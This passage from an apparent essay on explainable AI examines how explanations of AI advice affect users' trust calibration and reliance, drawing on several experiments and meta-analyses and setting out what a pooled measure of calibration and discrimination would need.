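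An invented example shows why both measures are necessary. Suppose that a model answers 70% of questions correctly. Its own confidence averages 80% when it is right and 50% when it is wrong, or 71% overall. Users' confidence in its answers averages 88% when it is right and 83% when it is wrong, or 86.5% overall. A general warning that lowers every user's confidence by 15.5 points would bring their average down to 71% and close the calibration gap. But users' confidence would still be only five points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, compared with 30 points for the model's.

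People overestimated how accurate the answers were when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the gaps may have changed since.

The finding about length is evidence that words can raise confidence without telling people anything useful about correctness. Similarly, in the study by Wang and colleagues, people who got only a confidence percentage from the faulty robot rated their understanding of its decision-making at 5.5 out of 7, against 3.7 for those who got no explanation, although the percentage contained no information about how the robot worked.

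But the percentage did help people make decisions, because it tended to be lower when the robot was wrong. An explanation can help people tell right outputs from wrong ones only if it differs between them or gives people something they can check against what they already know. Making an explanation longer does neither. People's feeling that they understand the system is a poor guide to whether an explanation meets either condition.

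Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated doesn't show whether it is. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea about a system of their choice. People who trusted the system more were also more likely to say that their trust matched its performance (standardised coefficient 0.63), and those who said so relied on it more (0.60). Someone who trusts a poor chatbot too much could give the same answers. Rehman acknowledges that the survey measured only perceived calibration, and that measuring actual calibration requires independent evidence of the system's performance.

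### What a meta-analysis of calibration would need

None of the meta-analyses discussed here pooled a measure of calibration. The nearest substitute is decision accuracy, and the average gain in accuracy from adding explanations to AI advice is small. Haag estimates it at g = 0.09 (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), and Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) estimate it at 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Sargent, Walters and Wickens separated routine work from recovery after failures, but their reliance figures don't show how often people followed wrong advice.

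To pool discrimination, an analyst would need four numbers from each experiment: the shares of right and of wrong advice that people followed, with and without the explanation. The effect would be

(h₁ − f₁) − (h₀ − f₀)

where 1 marks the group with the explanation and 0 the group without it. In Wright and colleagues' first experiment, giving a reason raised discrimination from 39 to 72 points, an effect of 33 points. The analyst would also need to know how much discrimination varied between people, because the same people respond to both kinds of advice and their answers are correlated.

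To pool the trust gap, an analyst would need the average, spread and number of trust ratings for each combination of reliability and transparency. The analyst can't get these numbers from correlations between explainability and trust, however many studies the correlations cover.

It would also help to know how accurate the system was and how accurate people were without it. Otherwise, a study like Lai and Tan's, in which the AI was much more accurate than its users, would look comparable to one in which the two were equally accurate.

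In an experiment with four equal groups, the change in the trust gap has twice the standard error of transparency's average effect on trust, so estimating it equally well takes four times as many people. Reliance on wrong advice is also hard to measure because good systems seldom give any. Wright and colleagues' participants each saw six wrong suggestions, and those who judged reviews for Bansal and colleagues saw eight in 50. Many experimenters have probably recorded the necessary data without publishing them separately, so an analyst could make progress by asking for the original records.

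### When people start by trusting too little

Supporters of explanations can correctly reply that a general rise in trust is an improvement if people trust a good system too little. The studies Patton cites show that people do sometimes reject correct advice. In about 8% of their decisions, Wang and colleagues' participants ignored a robot that was never wrong. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people guessed and the AI was usually right, so following it more made sense.

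Whether a general rise in reliance helps depends on how much of the advice people currently reject is right. In the opening example, radiologists without an explanation reject 30 pieces of advice, of which 24 are right, so following more of the rejected advice at random will usually help. With explanation B, they reject 24 pieces, of which 12 are right, and a further general rise in reliance would gain nothing. Even without explanations, Wright and colleagues' participants rejected about 3.6 suggestions each, and fewer than one of those was right, so a display that simply made them more trusting would have led to more mistakes.

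A general rise in trust also cannot make people more accurate than the system, since at best they follow all of its advice. To do better, they must reject some of its mistakes.

Designers also cannot assume that explanations will reduce distrust. People did not follow Wang and colleagues' perfect robot more when it explained itself. They followed 93% of its advice with no explanation, 93% with sensor readings and 88% with confidence percentages, though the drop was not significant. Their trust was already close to the top of the scale, which left little room for it to rise. A hospital that thinks its radiologists undervalue a classifier should first compare how often they follow it with how often it is right on the hospital's own films, including those on which they overruled it.
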